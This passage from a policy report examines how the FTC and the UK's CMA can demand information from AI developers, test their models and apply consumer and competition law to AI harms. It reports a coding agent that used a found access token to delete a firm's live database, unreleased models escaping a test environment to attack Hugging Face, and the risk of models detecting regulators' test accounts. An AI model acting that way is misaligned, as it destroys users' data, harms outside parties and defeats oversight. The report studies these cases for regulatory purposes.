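The FTC has not said who will analyse the material it demanded. CBS News reported that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands but declined to comment further on the investigation. The likely candidates are the consumer protection bureau's lawyers and investigators, helped by whatever technologists the OT still has. The agency could also hire outside experts, as it does for trials. There seems to be no public account of whether it has done so, or whether any government body that tests models is helping.

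Politics complicates the investigation. FTC chair Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created to deal with AI. In early October the group announced that companies must immediately report and fix safety incidents. These reports could give Ferguson information that would otherwise take months to obtain, but he is also making policy for the industry while investigating two of its leading firms. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to get more than its share of government scrutiny. The FTC sent Anthropic's executives the demands for testimony on the day the company began presenting its share offering to investors. The timing may be a coincidence, and OpenAI received the same kind of document demand as Anthropic.

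As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have accused either company of breaking the law.

### Chatbots in 2023, agents in 2026

The 2023 investigation was mainly about what a chatbot told people and what its maker did with their data. The product was on sale, and the people at risk were mostly its users or people they asked about. In 2026 the FTC is asking about things that models did, sometimes before they were on sale, and some of the victims were other organisations, such as Hugging Face. It is much less obvious that consumer protection law covers this kind of attack. The FTC is also still asking about marketing and privacy, so it may find an ordinary deception case in the documents even if the incidents themselves lead to no case.

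Part of the FTC's method suits the new subject better than the old one. A chatbot's false statement about a mayor may leave no trace except in one user's account. An agent that attacks a website runs commands and sends requests over a network, and both the developer and the victim may have records of these. Suppose a developer's log shows that its model first contacted the victim at 2 pm, while the victim's records show an intrusion from the same source at 1 pm. An investigator can ask why the developer's log is missing that hour. Comparing records in this way is similar to the FTC's work on Rite Aid's alerts, and staff can do it without access to the model.

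In other ways, the FTC is working as it did three years earlier. It asks the company for documents about safety and looks for differences between those documents and the company's promises. No published account of either investigation mentions a demand for a model's weights, for access to an unreleased model or for a new test. Such a request could be somewhere in the 50 pages, since the 2026 demands have not leaked. (Whether the FTC could enforce it is a separate matter.)

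Relying on documents is also riskier now, because an investigator who doubts a company's answers can't test an unreleased model as easily as they could test ChatGPT in 2023. The logs of the Hugging Face attack may show exactly what OpenAI's models did that day, but not how often the models would do it again or whether the safeguards OpenAI has added since would stop them.

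## Who could run tests on a company's model

Like anyone with an account, an official at the FTC or the CMA can send prompts to a public chatbot. To test an unreleased version, the official needs the company to run the prompts or provide access. To find out why a model responds as it does, the official also needs the company's instructions to the model, the training data or the model's weights. In 2023 neither agency had an explicit power to make a company test its model. The CMA got one in January 2025, but only for part of its work.

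### Testing as a customer

Both agencies could already gather evidence by using products open to the public. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 lets CMA officers make test purchases. The FTC used to send teenagers into shops to see whether they could buy violent video games, and in its 2013 survey 13 percent of them succeeded. Prompting a chatbot is a similar test and costs less.

A chatbot's answers depend on the model, on hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation, and often on a filter that checks the answer before the user sees it. An official with an ordinary account can't tell which of these caused a bad answer, or whether the company changed one of them between tests. A dishonest company could also detect the regulator's accounts and give them better answers. Volkswagen did something similar for years, using software that detected emissions tests and made its diesel cars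 run more cleanly during them.

### What the CMA told the Lords

In 2023, the House of Lords committee asked the CMA whether it was in a good position to audit language models and where its powers fell short. Hayter replied that the CMA would be "well-equipped" for empirical and technical audits. He also wrote that it was "unable to conduct tests on a firm's algorithms" and could not, for example, require a business to enter specific prompts and hand over the outputs.

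He thought this gap mattered because the CMA needed to examine AI systems in use so that it could detect breaches of the law, design suitable remedies and check that they worked.

There are two ways to reconcile Hayter's statements. He may have called the CMA well equipped because he expected the DMCC Act to give it a testing power within the three years the committee had asked about. But he also told the committee that this power would not extend to ordinary competition and consumer cases, so it can't justify a general claim. Or he may have meant that the CMA had the right staff, which is a reasonable claim for empirical audits of public products, or of any product whose maker cooperates.

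In 2023, the CMA would probably have struggled to carry out a technical audit of a language model without the developer's cooperation. It had no power to order the tests, could have had trouble getting internal API access or a detailed description of the training data, and had only 12 data scientists and engineers for all its work.

A company that wants to settle a case may agree to tests that the CMA could not have ordered. Hayter noted that binding commitments can include regular audits, and the CMA had already used commitments to get Google to run its Privacy Sandbox experiment. But the CMA first needs enough evidence to worry the company.

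### The testing power in the DMCC Act

Section 69 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lets the CMA send a company an information notice requiring it to "obtain or generate information", which can include performing a test that the CMA describes. The CMA could therefore write 1,000 prompts, require a company to run them on its model, and collect the answers. The section is in the Act's *Digital Markets* part and took effect on 1 January 2025.

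The CMA can also require a company to change how it treats some or all of its users. For example, it could make Google remove AI summaries from search results for 1 percent of British users, then compare how often they and other users click through to newspapers' websites. In the Privacy Sandbox case, it needed Google's agreement for such an experiment.

The company still runs the test. The CMA may send someone to watch only if the company is designated or under investigation for breaking the regime's rules, and only after the CMA considers that the company has failed to comply with a notice or to assist an appointed expert. A company could secretly run the test on a more cautious version of its model, and the CMA might not know it had a reason to watch. If the model is public, CMA staff could repeat some of the prompts through an ordinary account and look for differences, but they couldn't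 do that with an unreleased model.

The CMA's right to observe covers information and services anywhere in the world, but not premises, equipment or people outside the UK. The CMA could probably watch a test through a remote connection to a service in California, but it could not use this power to enter the data centre or make the engineers there explain what they were doing.

Section 79 is the most useful provision for a technical audit. It lets the CMA appoint a "skilled person" to write a report on a designated company, or on one it is investigating for a possible designation or breach, and make the company pay for it. The company must give that person whatever help the report reasonably requires, including access to information stored abroad. The CMA could appoint a machine-learning researcher to study a model's training data or weights, which would partly solve its recruitment problem.

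In a breach investigation, CMA officers with a warrant can also operate equipment they find on the premises to produce information. In principle, they could use a developer's computer in London to enter the prompts themselves.

The CMA has all these powers for its digital markets functions, which are deciding which very large firms to designate, setting rules for them and enforcing those rules. Even there, Hayter expected the CMA mostly to review the firms' own plans for checking their language models. This would save the CMA work and draw on the developer's engineers, who know the system best. But a company that writes its own test plan may leave out the test most likely to embarrass it. The CMA would need enough expertise to notice the omission, and could then use section 69 to order that test.

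### Which companies and products the regime covers

The CMA can give a company strategic market status (SMS) in a particular digital activity, such as internet search. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. It must also have annual turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. A designation normally lasts five years and doesn't imply wrongdoing.

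The CMA has made three Strategic Market Status designations, all in October 2025. The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft* lists them as Google's search business, Apple's mobile platform and Google's mobile platform. The Microsoft case may lead to a fourth.

| Company and activity | Status in early December 2026 | AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Google, search and search advertising | Designated | AI Overviews and AI Mode are covered; the Gemini assistant is not |
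| Apple, mobile platform | Designated | The designation concerns the platform, not a particular model |
| Google, mobile platform | Designated | The same |
| Microsoft, business software | Proposed in October 2026; decision due by 13 February 2027 | The investigation includes Copilot |

AI Overviews are the summaries above Google's search results, and AI Mode is a separate tab with longer AI-written answers. In its *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025), the CMA considered including the Gemini assistant as well, because some people use it like a search engine. It found the evidence mixed and the market for assistants small and fast-changing. It can add Gemini's search-like uses later if it holds a public consultation first.

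The CMA has not designated OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. It treated ChatGPT as a possible competitor to Google, and found that people made far fewer search-like queries to AI assistants than to Google, which received more than 90 percent of UK searches. Designation depends on market power, so a developer with one of the most capable models can still fall outside the regime.

Under section 69, the CMA can send an information notice to any person, not only designated companies, if it considers the information relevant to its digital markets work. OpenAI gave it figures for the Google investigation, which the CMA used to publish an estimate of one to two billion British ChatGPT queries in June 2025. The CMA could also use section 69 to require tests. If it wanted to know whether Gemini had become a search service, it could require Google to run a sample of typical searches through Gemini and report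 how often the assistant used Google's search results.

The CMA might be able to make OpenAI run a test too. In September 2026, the CMA (2026) proposed that Google include AI assistants in the menus where Android and Chrome users choose a search service. Google would have to ensure that any service in the menu credited publishers fairly. To decide whether the rule was workable, the CMA could arguably require OpenAI to ask ChatGPT 1,000 questions about the news and record which sources it credited. The CMA couldn't use the same power to test whether ChatGPT would help someone build a weapon, because that has nothing to do with Google's position in search.

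Microsoft's case could bring Copilot, another widely used AI product, into the regime. The CMA named Copilot alongside Windows, Word, Excel and Teams when it opened the investigation in May 2026. The agency is examining whether Microsoft's bundling harms competitors, including rivals to Copilot, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*. The consultation has closed, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). The CMA can order relevant tests or appoint an expert before it makes a final decision. Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so testing it might also provide some evidence about OpenAI, which is outside the regime.

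The CMA does not appear to have announced any use of its testing power on an AI model. It may have used the power privately, since it doesn't normally publish its information notices. Publicly, it has mainly responded to Google's AI by setting rules for the company. In June 2026 it required Google to let publishers opt out of AI features in search, then imposed rules on fair ranking and on users' ability to move their data. Tests would be a natural way to check whether Google follows the ranking rule.

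### Meta's Muse and the plan to extend the power

On 24 November 2026 Meta launched Muse in the UK. Muse is a personal AI agent that can carry out tasks for its user. Because Meta has no designation, the CMA dealt with the launch under consumer law. After discussing the product with the CMA for several weeks, Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to users. On the day of the launch, the CMA (2026) said it would review how Muse "functions in practice".

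The CMA can do some of this testing with ordinary accounts, although an agent takes more work to test than a chatbot. To test whether Muse spends money without permission, an official would need a convincing fake user with an email inbox, a payment card and a few months of messages. The CMA has also set up a form where people can report problems with AI agents. These reports may reveal failures that a short test would miss, but they won't show how common the failures are. Meta will have much better evidence in its logs. In an ordinary consumer case, the CMA can demand those records, but it can't demand a new test.

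In its guidance, the CMA already expects businesses to test AI agents themselves before using them with customers and to check their performance regularly afterwards, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026). A business is responsible for what its agent does, even if another company built it. The CMA can now fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court, which gives businesses a strong reason to take the guidance seriously. But if a company has done little testing, it will have few results to provide when the CMA asks for them.

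The Department for Business and Trade's *Refining our competition regime*, a consultation that ended in March 2026, proposed giving the CMA stronger powers to investigate algorithms in both competition and consumer cases. The law firm Wiggin explained that these could include making a business produce simulated outputs or perform particular demonstrations. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* adds A/B tests, which are randomised trials of different versions of a product.

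In its *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* response, the CMA agreed and asked the government not to limit the new power to algorithms. This makes sense for AI products, because a misleading answer may come from the model, the hidden instructions or the screen design, and a company could spend months arguing about which of these counts as an algorithm.

The government announced a Competition Reform Bill in May 2026, before publishing its response to the consultation, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*. The wider testing power does not appear to have become law by early December, so the CMA still seems unable to order a test of Muse in a consumer case, three years after Hayter described the problem.

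### What the FTC can demand

The FTC has no equivalent of section 69. Section 20 of the FTC Act, which governs civil investigative demands, lists documents, physical objects, written reports or answers, and testimony. Section 6(b) lists only reports and written answers, though the agency can choose their form. Neither section mentions tests or demonstrations.

A lawyer for the FTC could argue that "reports" includes the results of a test. The agency often requires companies to compile new figures, and running 1,000 prompts would take an engineer less time than compiling many of them. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order for detailed new reports from salt producers. The Court held that an agency may investigate just to check that a company is obeying the law, provided the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably definite and relevant.

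The company would reply that a count of past sales reports what it has already done, while a test would require it to do something new. It could add that Congress has never given the FTC the explicit power that Parliament gave the CMA. This seems the stronger argument, though no court appears to have decided the question for an AI model. The FTC could still include a test in a demand, and the company might run it to avoid a public fight. If the company refused, the FTC would have to persuade a federal judge to enforce the demand.

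The FTC may have a better claim to the model itself. Its procedural rules let it require documents and electronic data for copying, testing and sampling. A model's weights are electronic data, so the FTC could argue that it may demand a copy and run its own tests. The company would object that the weights are among its most valuable secrets. If the FTC won, it would need suitable processors, engineers and very good security. For most consumer protection cases, agreeing on supervised API access would be far easier.

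Once the FTC sues a company in federal court, it can ask to inspect and test the company's data under the court's rules for gathering evidence. *The New York Times* used the same rules in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to have experts search the company's training data on computers that OpenAI provided. That search was closer to a technical audit than anything in the FTC's published AI cases. But the FTC needs reason to believe that a company is breaking the law before it can sue, and it may need to run tests to find that out.

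### Tests after a settlement

The FTC has much more freedom to require tests when it settles a case, because a company can agree in a consent order to duties that no statute lists. For example, if Rite Aid returns to facial recognition after its ban, it must regularly test the system in conditions like those in its stores. The FTC also required the company to hire an independent assessor for its data security. Breaking an FTC order can bring penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, so companies have a much stronger reason to keep these promises than voluntary ones.

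An AI developer could agree to similar terms. An order might require it to test each new version of its chatbot with teenagers' questions about dieting, let an outside evaluator repeat the test, and send both sets of results to the FTC.

Outside assessment doesn't always work well. A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to have its privacy programme assessed every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the company's privacy controls effective for 2015 to 2017, but Facebook had learned in December 2015 that an app developer had passed millions of users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. An assessor that the company selects and pays may focus on whether the company followed its own procedures. For an AI model, the FTC would do better to specify the behaviour to test and the failure rate it will accept.

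### A test of a shopping assistant

Suppose a company owns both an AI assistant and an online shop, and competitors complain that the assistant favours the shop. A regulator writes 500 pairs of prompts. Each prompt describes two offers for a kettle, one cheaper and the other with faster delivery. In the first prompt of each pair, the cheaper offer comes from the company's shop. The second prompt is identical except that the shops' names are swapped.

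An assistant that ignores the names will choose the same offer both times, whether it gives more weight to price or delivery, so it will choose the company's shop in 50 percent of its answers. The assistant in this test chooses that shop 620 times, or 62 percent.

The standard error measures how much such a percentage would typically vary by chance. For 1,000 independent answers it is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, and the 12-point difference is more than seven times that. Answers within a pair may not be independent, but even in the worst case the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and chance would still be a very poor explanation for the difference. The totals also mean that the assistant chose the company's shop both times in at least 120 pairs.

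The regulator now knows that the name affects the answer, but not why. The company may have told the assistant to promote its shop, or the training data may have contained more praise of that shop, perhaps because its service is better. Staff could repeat the test with an invented shop in place of the competitor, or put the same prompts to another company's assistant. To learn what the company intended, they would need its emails and its instructions to the model.

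| Step | CMA in 2023 | CMA now | FTC in 2023 and now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the prompts to the public assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make the company run them on an unreleased version | No | Yes, if relevant to its digital markets work; otherwise no | No explicit power; it could ask and might have to fight in court |
| Get existing test results, instructions and emails | Yes, in a formal investigation | Yes, in a formal investigation | Yes, with a CID; written answers with a 6(b) order |
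| Have an expert examine the model's internals | Only if the company agreed | Yes, if the company is designated or under a digital markets investigation | Possibly, by demanding the data or through a lawsuit |
| Require more tests after the case | Yes, through commitments or an order | Yes, including through rules for designated firms | Yes, through an order |

In 2023, either agency could have produced the 62 percent figure in an afternoon and then demanded the documents that might explain it. The CMA's new power would make the biggest difference if the company replied that it had already fixed the problem in a version due for release next month. The CMA could require a designated company to run the prompts on that version and hand over every answer. The FTC would probably have to accept the company's own results or wait for the release. Either regulator should write new prompts, because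 the company could have trained the assistant to be fair only about kettles.

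## Which frontier AI risks consumer and competition law can reach

A test result is useful to a regulator only if it helps to prove a breach of a law that the regulator enforces. At the FTC that law is usually Section 5, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Congress kept the wording general because it expected any list of banned practices to go out of date quickly. The FTC explained its reading of "unfair" in a 1980 statement and of "deceptive" in a 1983 statement, and its lawyers would start from those statements in a case about an AI agent.

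### The deception and unfairness tests

The FTC (1983) considers a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers. If a company is addressing a particular group, such as children, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. A claim, omission or practice is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or do, and the FTC presumes this of express claims and claims that significantly involve safety. It doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled. A claim is also deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for it.

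In its 1980 statement, the FTC said a practice is unfair only if it involves a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Financial loss usually counts as substantial injury, while emotional distress usually doesn't. The FTC said it is not concerned with "merely speculative" harm, but added in a footnote that a significant risk of concrete harm can be enough. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it poses such a risk or the harm is merely speculative.

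In the 1970s the FTC used its power over unfair practices against conduct it thought contrary to public policy, which alarmed Congress. Congress wrote the injury test into the FTC Act in 1994, as the FTC recounts. The agency therefore can't base a case mainly on a general policy in favour of safe AI, and has to show that a practice has hurt people or is likely to.

### A false claim about a model's safety

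Suppose a developer tells schools that its chatbot refused 99 percent of requests for help with weapons in independent tests. This is the easiest kind of case because the claim is express, specific and about safety. If no independent test took place, the FTC can prove deception from documents alone. If the tests covered only short conversations, but pupils talk to the chatbot for hours, FTC staff would need evidence about long conversations. At the advertised rate, the chatbot should fail in about five of 500 long test conversations. If it failed in 60, the claim would be badly misleading for how schools use the product.

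Vaguer language is safer for the company. The FTC generally doesn't pursue obvious exaggeration or honestly held opinions. "We believe this model poses no catastrophic risk" is an opinion, but it becomes actionable if the company doesn't believe it, or if readers reasonably take it to imply facts that are false. The best evidence would then be an internal memo in which the safety team reached the opposite conclusion, which investigators could find without running the model.

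A company might also argue that a sentence deep in a technical report written for researchers does not affect what anyone buys. That argument would be fair for a parent choosing a homework helper, but weaker for a bank that reads such reports before signing a contract.

Saying nothing about a risk is safer still, but it doesn't always protect a developer. Selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose, so a developer that sells a medical chatbot and knows it recommends dangerous doses can't avoid liability by staying silent. But few people buy a chatbot assuming that someone has tested whether it can help make a pathogen, so a developer that never mentions the subject probably hasn't deceived them.

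### An agent that deletes its user's data

In late April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, recounts that the agent hit a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used the token to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database.

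An unfairness case about an incident like this could succeed. The loss is concrete, and the FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers. The two sides would argue over whether the customer could have avoided the loss. The agent's maker would say that the customer left a powerful token where the agent could find it and should have kept separate backups. The FTC could answer that a customer who asks an agent to fix one problem has no reason to expect it to search for other credentials. In a footnote to the 1980 statement, the agency observed that people can in some sense avoid any injury, for example by hiring experts to test every product, but that this may be too expensive to be practical.

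The FTC could challenge only the practice of letting coding agents delete data without asking. That would be easier to defend on the benefits side of the test than challenging the whole product, which saves users a great deal of time. Suppose an agent performs 10 million tasks a month and wrongly deletes something in one of every 50,000, at an average cost of $5,000. That is 200 incidents and $1 million in losses a month. If 2 million of the tasks involve a deletion, and confirming each one takes the user three seconds, the confirmations take about 1,700 hours, worth $50,000 at $30 an hour. Even if half the users clicked "yes" without reading, the prompt would prevent $500,000 of losses.

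To make that calculation for a real product, the FTC would need the developer's logs and incident reports. It would also need to know which company to pursue, since one firm may supply the model and another the software that gives it access to files. An empirical audit would help identify the right company. Using ordinary accounts, staff could build a dummy company with fake data, leave an access token where a model could find it, and run the same task with several models in the same tool, then with the same model in several tools. If every model deletes the volume in one tool and none does in the others, the tool is the more likely cause.

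### An unreleased model that attacks a stranger's website

In the third case, a developer is testing an unreleased model. The model escapes its test environment and breaks into a website whose owner has never dealt with the developer, much as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

Deception is a poor fit because the developer told the website's owner nothing and so can't have misled them. The FTC would need to identify a statement to somebody else, such as an assurance to business customers that dangerous models never have internet access during testing, and show that the assurance mattered to those customers.

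Unfairness works better than expected in some respects. The victim never chose to use the model, so could not reasonably have avoided the injury. The victim also doesn't have to be a customer. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld an unfairness case against a website that sold people's telephone records, although those people had no dealings with the site. Testing models for hacking skills has real benefits, but poor isolation adds little to them, so the FTC could again challenge the missing safeguard rather than the testing.

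The difficult part is proving substantial injury to consumers. If the model stole the passwords of 50,000 users, the FTC can meet that requirement. If it used some of the website's computing power for an hour and the owner fixed the hole the same day, the harm may be trivial, and the agency would have to argue that the developer's practices create a significant risk of something worse. That argument needs technical evidence about how the developer isolated the model, whether earlier tests had revealed the risk, and what better isolation would have cost. The best evidence on the risk of a repeat would come from running the same model on the same task a few hundred times inside a sealed copy of the environment, which the FTC can't do without the developer's help.

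The FTC could have a case under Section 5 where a prosecutor doesn't, because unfairness does not depend on intent. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires someone to "intentionally access" a computer. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports that the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that hacking laws were badly suited to autonomous agents for this reason. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that other experts share this doubt, even though the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules.

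Consumer and competition law offers hardly any basis for a case if a model escapes without harming anyone or deceives only its testers, though an AI safety researcher might consider either the most alarming finding of the year.

### How much leverage existing law gives

Many people have argued that agencies should use the laws they have. In 2023 Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, both former FTC officials, wrote that the agency could regulate AI without new legislation, according to the AI Now Institute's *Experts say AI poses extinction level of risk*. That October, Lina Khan said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books" (The Washington Times, 2023). In *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*, Klarman and Conner (2024) also wanted to begin with vigorous enforcement of existing laws.

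The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, made the most detailed version of the argument for frontier models in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (July 2024). It ranked the FTC's consumer protection powers among the five most promising tools the US government had, and based its argument on the agency's data security cases. Congress never gave the FTC a general data security law, so the agency sued companies under Section 5 for failing to take reasonable precautions. Most settled, and agreed to follow specified practices and accept outside audits. In several cases the FTC also made companies delete models built with illegally collected data. LawAI suggested that the FTC could treat the release of a model developed without good safety practices in the same way, and so build something like a licensing system one case at a time.

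The comparison is encouraging, but the data security cases had two advantages. They usually followed a theft of card numbers or other personal data, so the victims could be counted. Engineers also broadly agreed on the basic precautions, such as encrypting passwords. Even then, an appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, in 2018 because the order required a "reasonable" security programme without defining what that meant. An order to follow good practice in AI safety would be more vulnerable, because developers still disagree about what good practice is.

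Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, warned against using settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject, because other companies change their behaviour in response to a theory that no judge has tested. She was writing about another AI case, but her objection applies directly to licensing by settlement.

Public promises offer a firmer basis for enforcement. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, told the White House that they would have their systems tested internally and externally before release. The commitments were not enforceable in themselves, but the FTC's 1983 statement lists failure to perform promised services among deceptive practices, and the agency has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary privacy schemes. If a developer repeats the testing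 promise on its product pages but releases a model on 1 March, and its contract with the outside tester begins on 10 March, the FTC could make a good case from the contract and the two dates.

A promise has to be specific enough for the FTC to show that a company broke it. "External testing" could mean six weeks of work by specialists or two days by one consultant, and a company that did the minimum would have kept its word. The FTC would also have to show that a pledge made to a president reached consumers and affected their choices. Strict enforcement could lead developers to promise less next time, but it is probably still worthwhile, because customers and officials can't rely on promises that companies can break without consequence.

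The same question has come up again over the commitments that leading developers made at the White House in late September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC can enforce those too. Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies a "proven failure" and asked Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

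### Small chances of very large harm

LawAI described the FTC's powers as a stop-gap rather than a replacement for legislation, and repeated other commentators' view that the unfairness test would be an "awkward tool" for risks such as weapons development. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, similarly wrote that federal agencies had crucial tools but expected them to struggle to oversee AI.

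A low probability of harm doesn't rule out an unfairness case. The FTC attached its 1980 statement to its decision in *International Harvester* (1984), which concerned tractors whose fuel could spurt out when someone opened the cap. Serious accidents had affected roughly one tractor in 100,000, but at least one person had died and others had been badly burned. The FTC held that failing to warn farmers was unfair, partly because a warning would have cost so little.

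If an expert puts the chance that a new model helps someone kill a million people at one in 100,000, the expected toll is ten deaths, which is worse than the tractors. The FTC could count burned farmers, but it would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened from the expert's judgement and tests of what the model can do. The developer would hire another expert who put the chance at one in a billion. The statute also requires that a practice "causes or is likely to cause" injury. In the LabMD case, the FTC argued that a small chance of a large harm could qualify as likely. The appeals court doubted this when it put the agency's order on hold in 2016, because it did not read "likely" to include things with a low likelihood.

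The 1980 statement also says that it may not be appropriate for the FTC to act on health and safety matters that mainly belong to another agency. The FTC had once rejected a petition for fuller disclosure of aerosol propellants because scientific and legislative bodies with more expertise were already studying them. Deferring makes sense as long as a better-qualified body has the power to act. For a model that might help with pathogens, however, the qualified people may work in a body that can test the model but can't issue orders.

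So the critics seem right about catastrophic risk, at least until a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm. They are less right about internal risks in general, because the third case shows that an unreleased model can injure people outside the company.

### Rytr and the misuse of general tools

In all three cases above, the company's own words or software caused the harm. The FTC's commissioners have disagreed most sharply about harm caused by customers who misuse a model.

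Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 templates for emails, blogs, song lyrics and other text. One template generated customer reviews from a few keywords, often adding specific details the user had not supplied. In a September 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the service was likely to fill the market with a "glut of fake reviews" (quoted in Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*). According to the complaint, 24 subscribers had each produced more than 10,000 reviews. The agency alleged that the tool was unfair and gave users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service for writing reviews, and the FTC made the ban final that December.

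Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the theory would also outlaw pencils and word processors, since people can use those to write fake reviews too. In his view, a company that sells a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will break the law with the tool. He added that "Congress has not given us the power to regulate AI". Holyoak argued that the FTC had ignored the tool's benefits. For example, an honest dog owner reviewing a shampoo might see shedding mentioned in the tool's draft, realise that the dog has been shedding more, and write a more useful review.

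Both dissenters noted that the complaint did not identify a single Rytr review that anyone had posted. Technologists might have been able to fill this serious gap. If Rytr had kept the text of its heaviest users' reviews, staff could have searched shopping sites for matching passages. A few hundred matches from one account, praising products its owner had never bought, would have shown actual deception and might have shown that Rytr had reason to know about it. Without that evidence, Ferguson's argument was stronger. Still, it is strange for one subscriber to generate 10,000 reviews with a drafting aid, and comparing Rytr to a pencil doesn't explain it.

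In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC voted two to none to set aside its consent order against the AI company Rytr. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the complaint did not describe a violation. It listed three situations in which the agency considers a company liable for supplying the means of deception: giving sellers misleading marketing material, selling an inherently deceptive product, and supplying someone the company knows, or has reason to know, will break the law. Lawyers quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* said the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, and had nearly always modified the order rather than cancelling it.

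This weakens LawAI's proposal, which relied partly on the same theory. A frontier model has far more lawful uses than a tool that writes reviews. A developer that keeps serving an account after its own monitoring has flagged it for fraud could still be liable, and its abuse logs would be the main evidence. But a developer that merely knows that some unidentified users will commit fraud seems safe from liability. The theory also requires an underlying breach of Section 5, so it would be of little use against a company whose model helped someone build a weapon.

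### Accuracy and agents in 2026

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. It was worried that companies might be adjusting their models in ways consumers wouldn't expect, and that answers might be "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives" (quoted in R Street Institute, *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, 2026). The institute, a free-market think tank, shared the FTC's concern about conflicting state AI laws but argued that Section 5 does not give the agency unlimited power to police speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth".

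The critics' case is strong, but it doesn't cover a company that advertises a neutral chatbot and secretly instructs it to play down one party's failures. That is an ordinary deception case. FTC staff would need the hidden instructions, and could compare the chatbot's answers with and without them. But if a model leans one way because of its training data, the FTC would have to decide what an undistorted answer looks like. Senator Cruz had raised that objection under the previous administration. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Ferguson's remark that Congress had not given the agency power over AI.

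It could also affect safety. A model that declines to explain how to culture a dangerous virus is deliberately withholding accurate information. The language quoted above concerns undisclosed ideological aims, so a developer's published refusal policy should be legally safe, but a cautious lawyer might want that confirmed in the final statement.

Ferguson discussed AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports him as saying that companies used human-sounding language about their agents to avoid responsibility for what the companies had caused. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also thought it was too early for new laws. Five days later, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

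His position is more consistent than it may look. Rytr's customers were independent people who might or might not have lied, and the FTC had found no victim. The law does not treat an agent as independent in that way, and Hugging Face was a real target. His comparison with a tool is less convincing, because nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete the database. The FTC would have to show that the company was careless in giving the agent too much access or too few limits.

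Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will in effect need tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied. Ferguson's speech can't create a legal duty to keep such logs, but a company without them would find it hard to contradict the FTC's account of what its agent did.

### Fake reviews as a safety problem

The first of the British government's five principles for AI in 2023 was "safety, security and robustness". When the House of Lords committee asked how the CMA would apply them, Hayter pointed to an enforcement case about fake reviews on Amazon and Google. The CMA was asking, among other things, whether the AI systems that detect such reviews were "sufficiently robust to circumvention by bad actors". Google gave the CMA undertakings in January 2025, and Amazon did so in June.

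The CMA's answer is technically quite a good one, though it may seem small for a question about safety. A detector that catches fake reviews only until sellers vary the wording has the same fault as a chatbot whose safeguards fail when a user rephrases a forbidden request. To measure either, a tester plays the adversary, keeps changing the attack, and records how often it gets through. The CMA applied the technical property that the government had named to the harm in its remit, which is misleading shoppers. It has no case if the rephrased request is for a nerve agent, even though the technical failure is the same.

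Under UK law, the three earlier cases rank in roughly the same order of difficulty. A false safety claim is a misleading practice if it is likely to change the average consumer's purchasing decision. For the damaged account, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 is more specific than anything in Section 5. If digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented it, the trader must repair the damage or pay compensation. Only individuals have this right, so a business like PocketOS could not use it. The CMA could do very little about an unreleased model that attacks a stranger, because consumer law governs how traders treat consumers, and nobody in that case has sold or offered anything.

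### Competition and the pressure to release quickly

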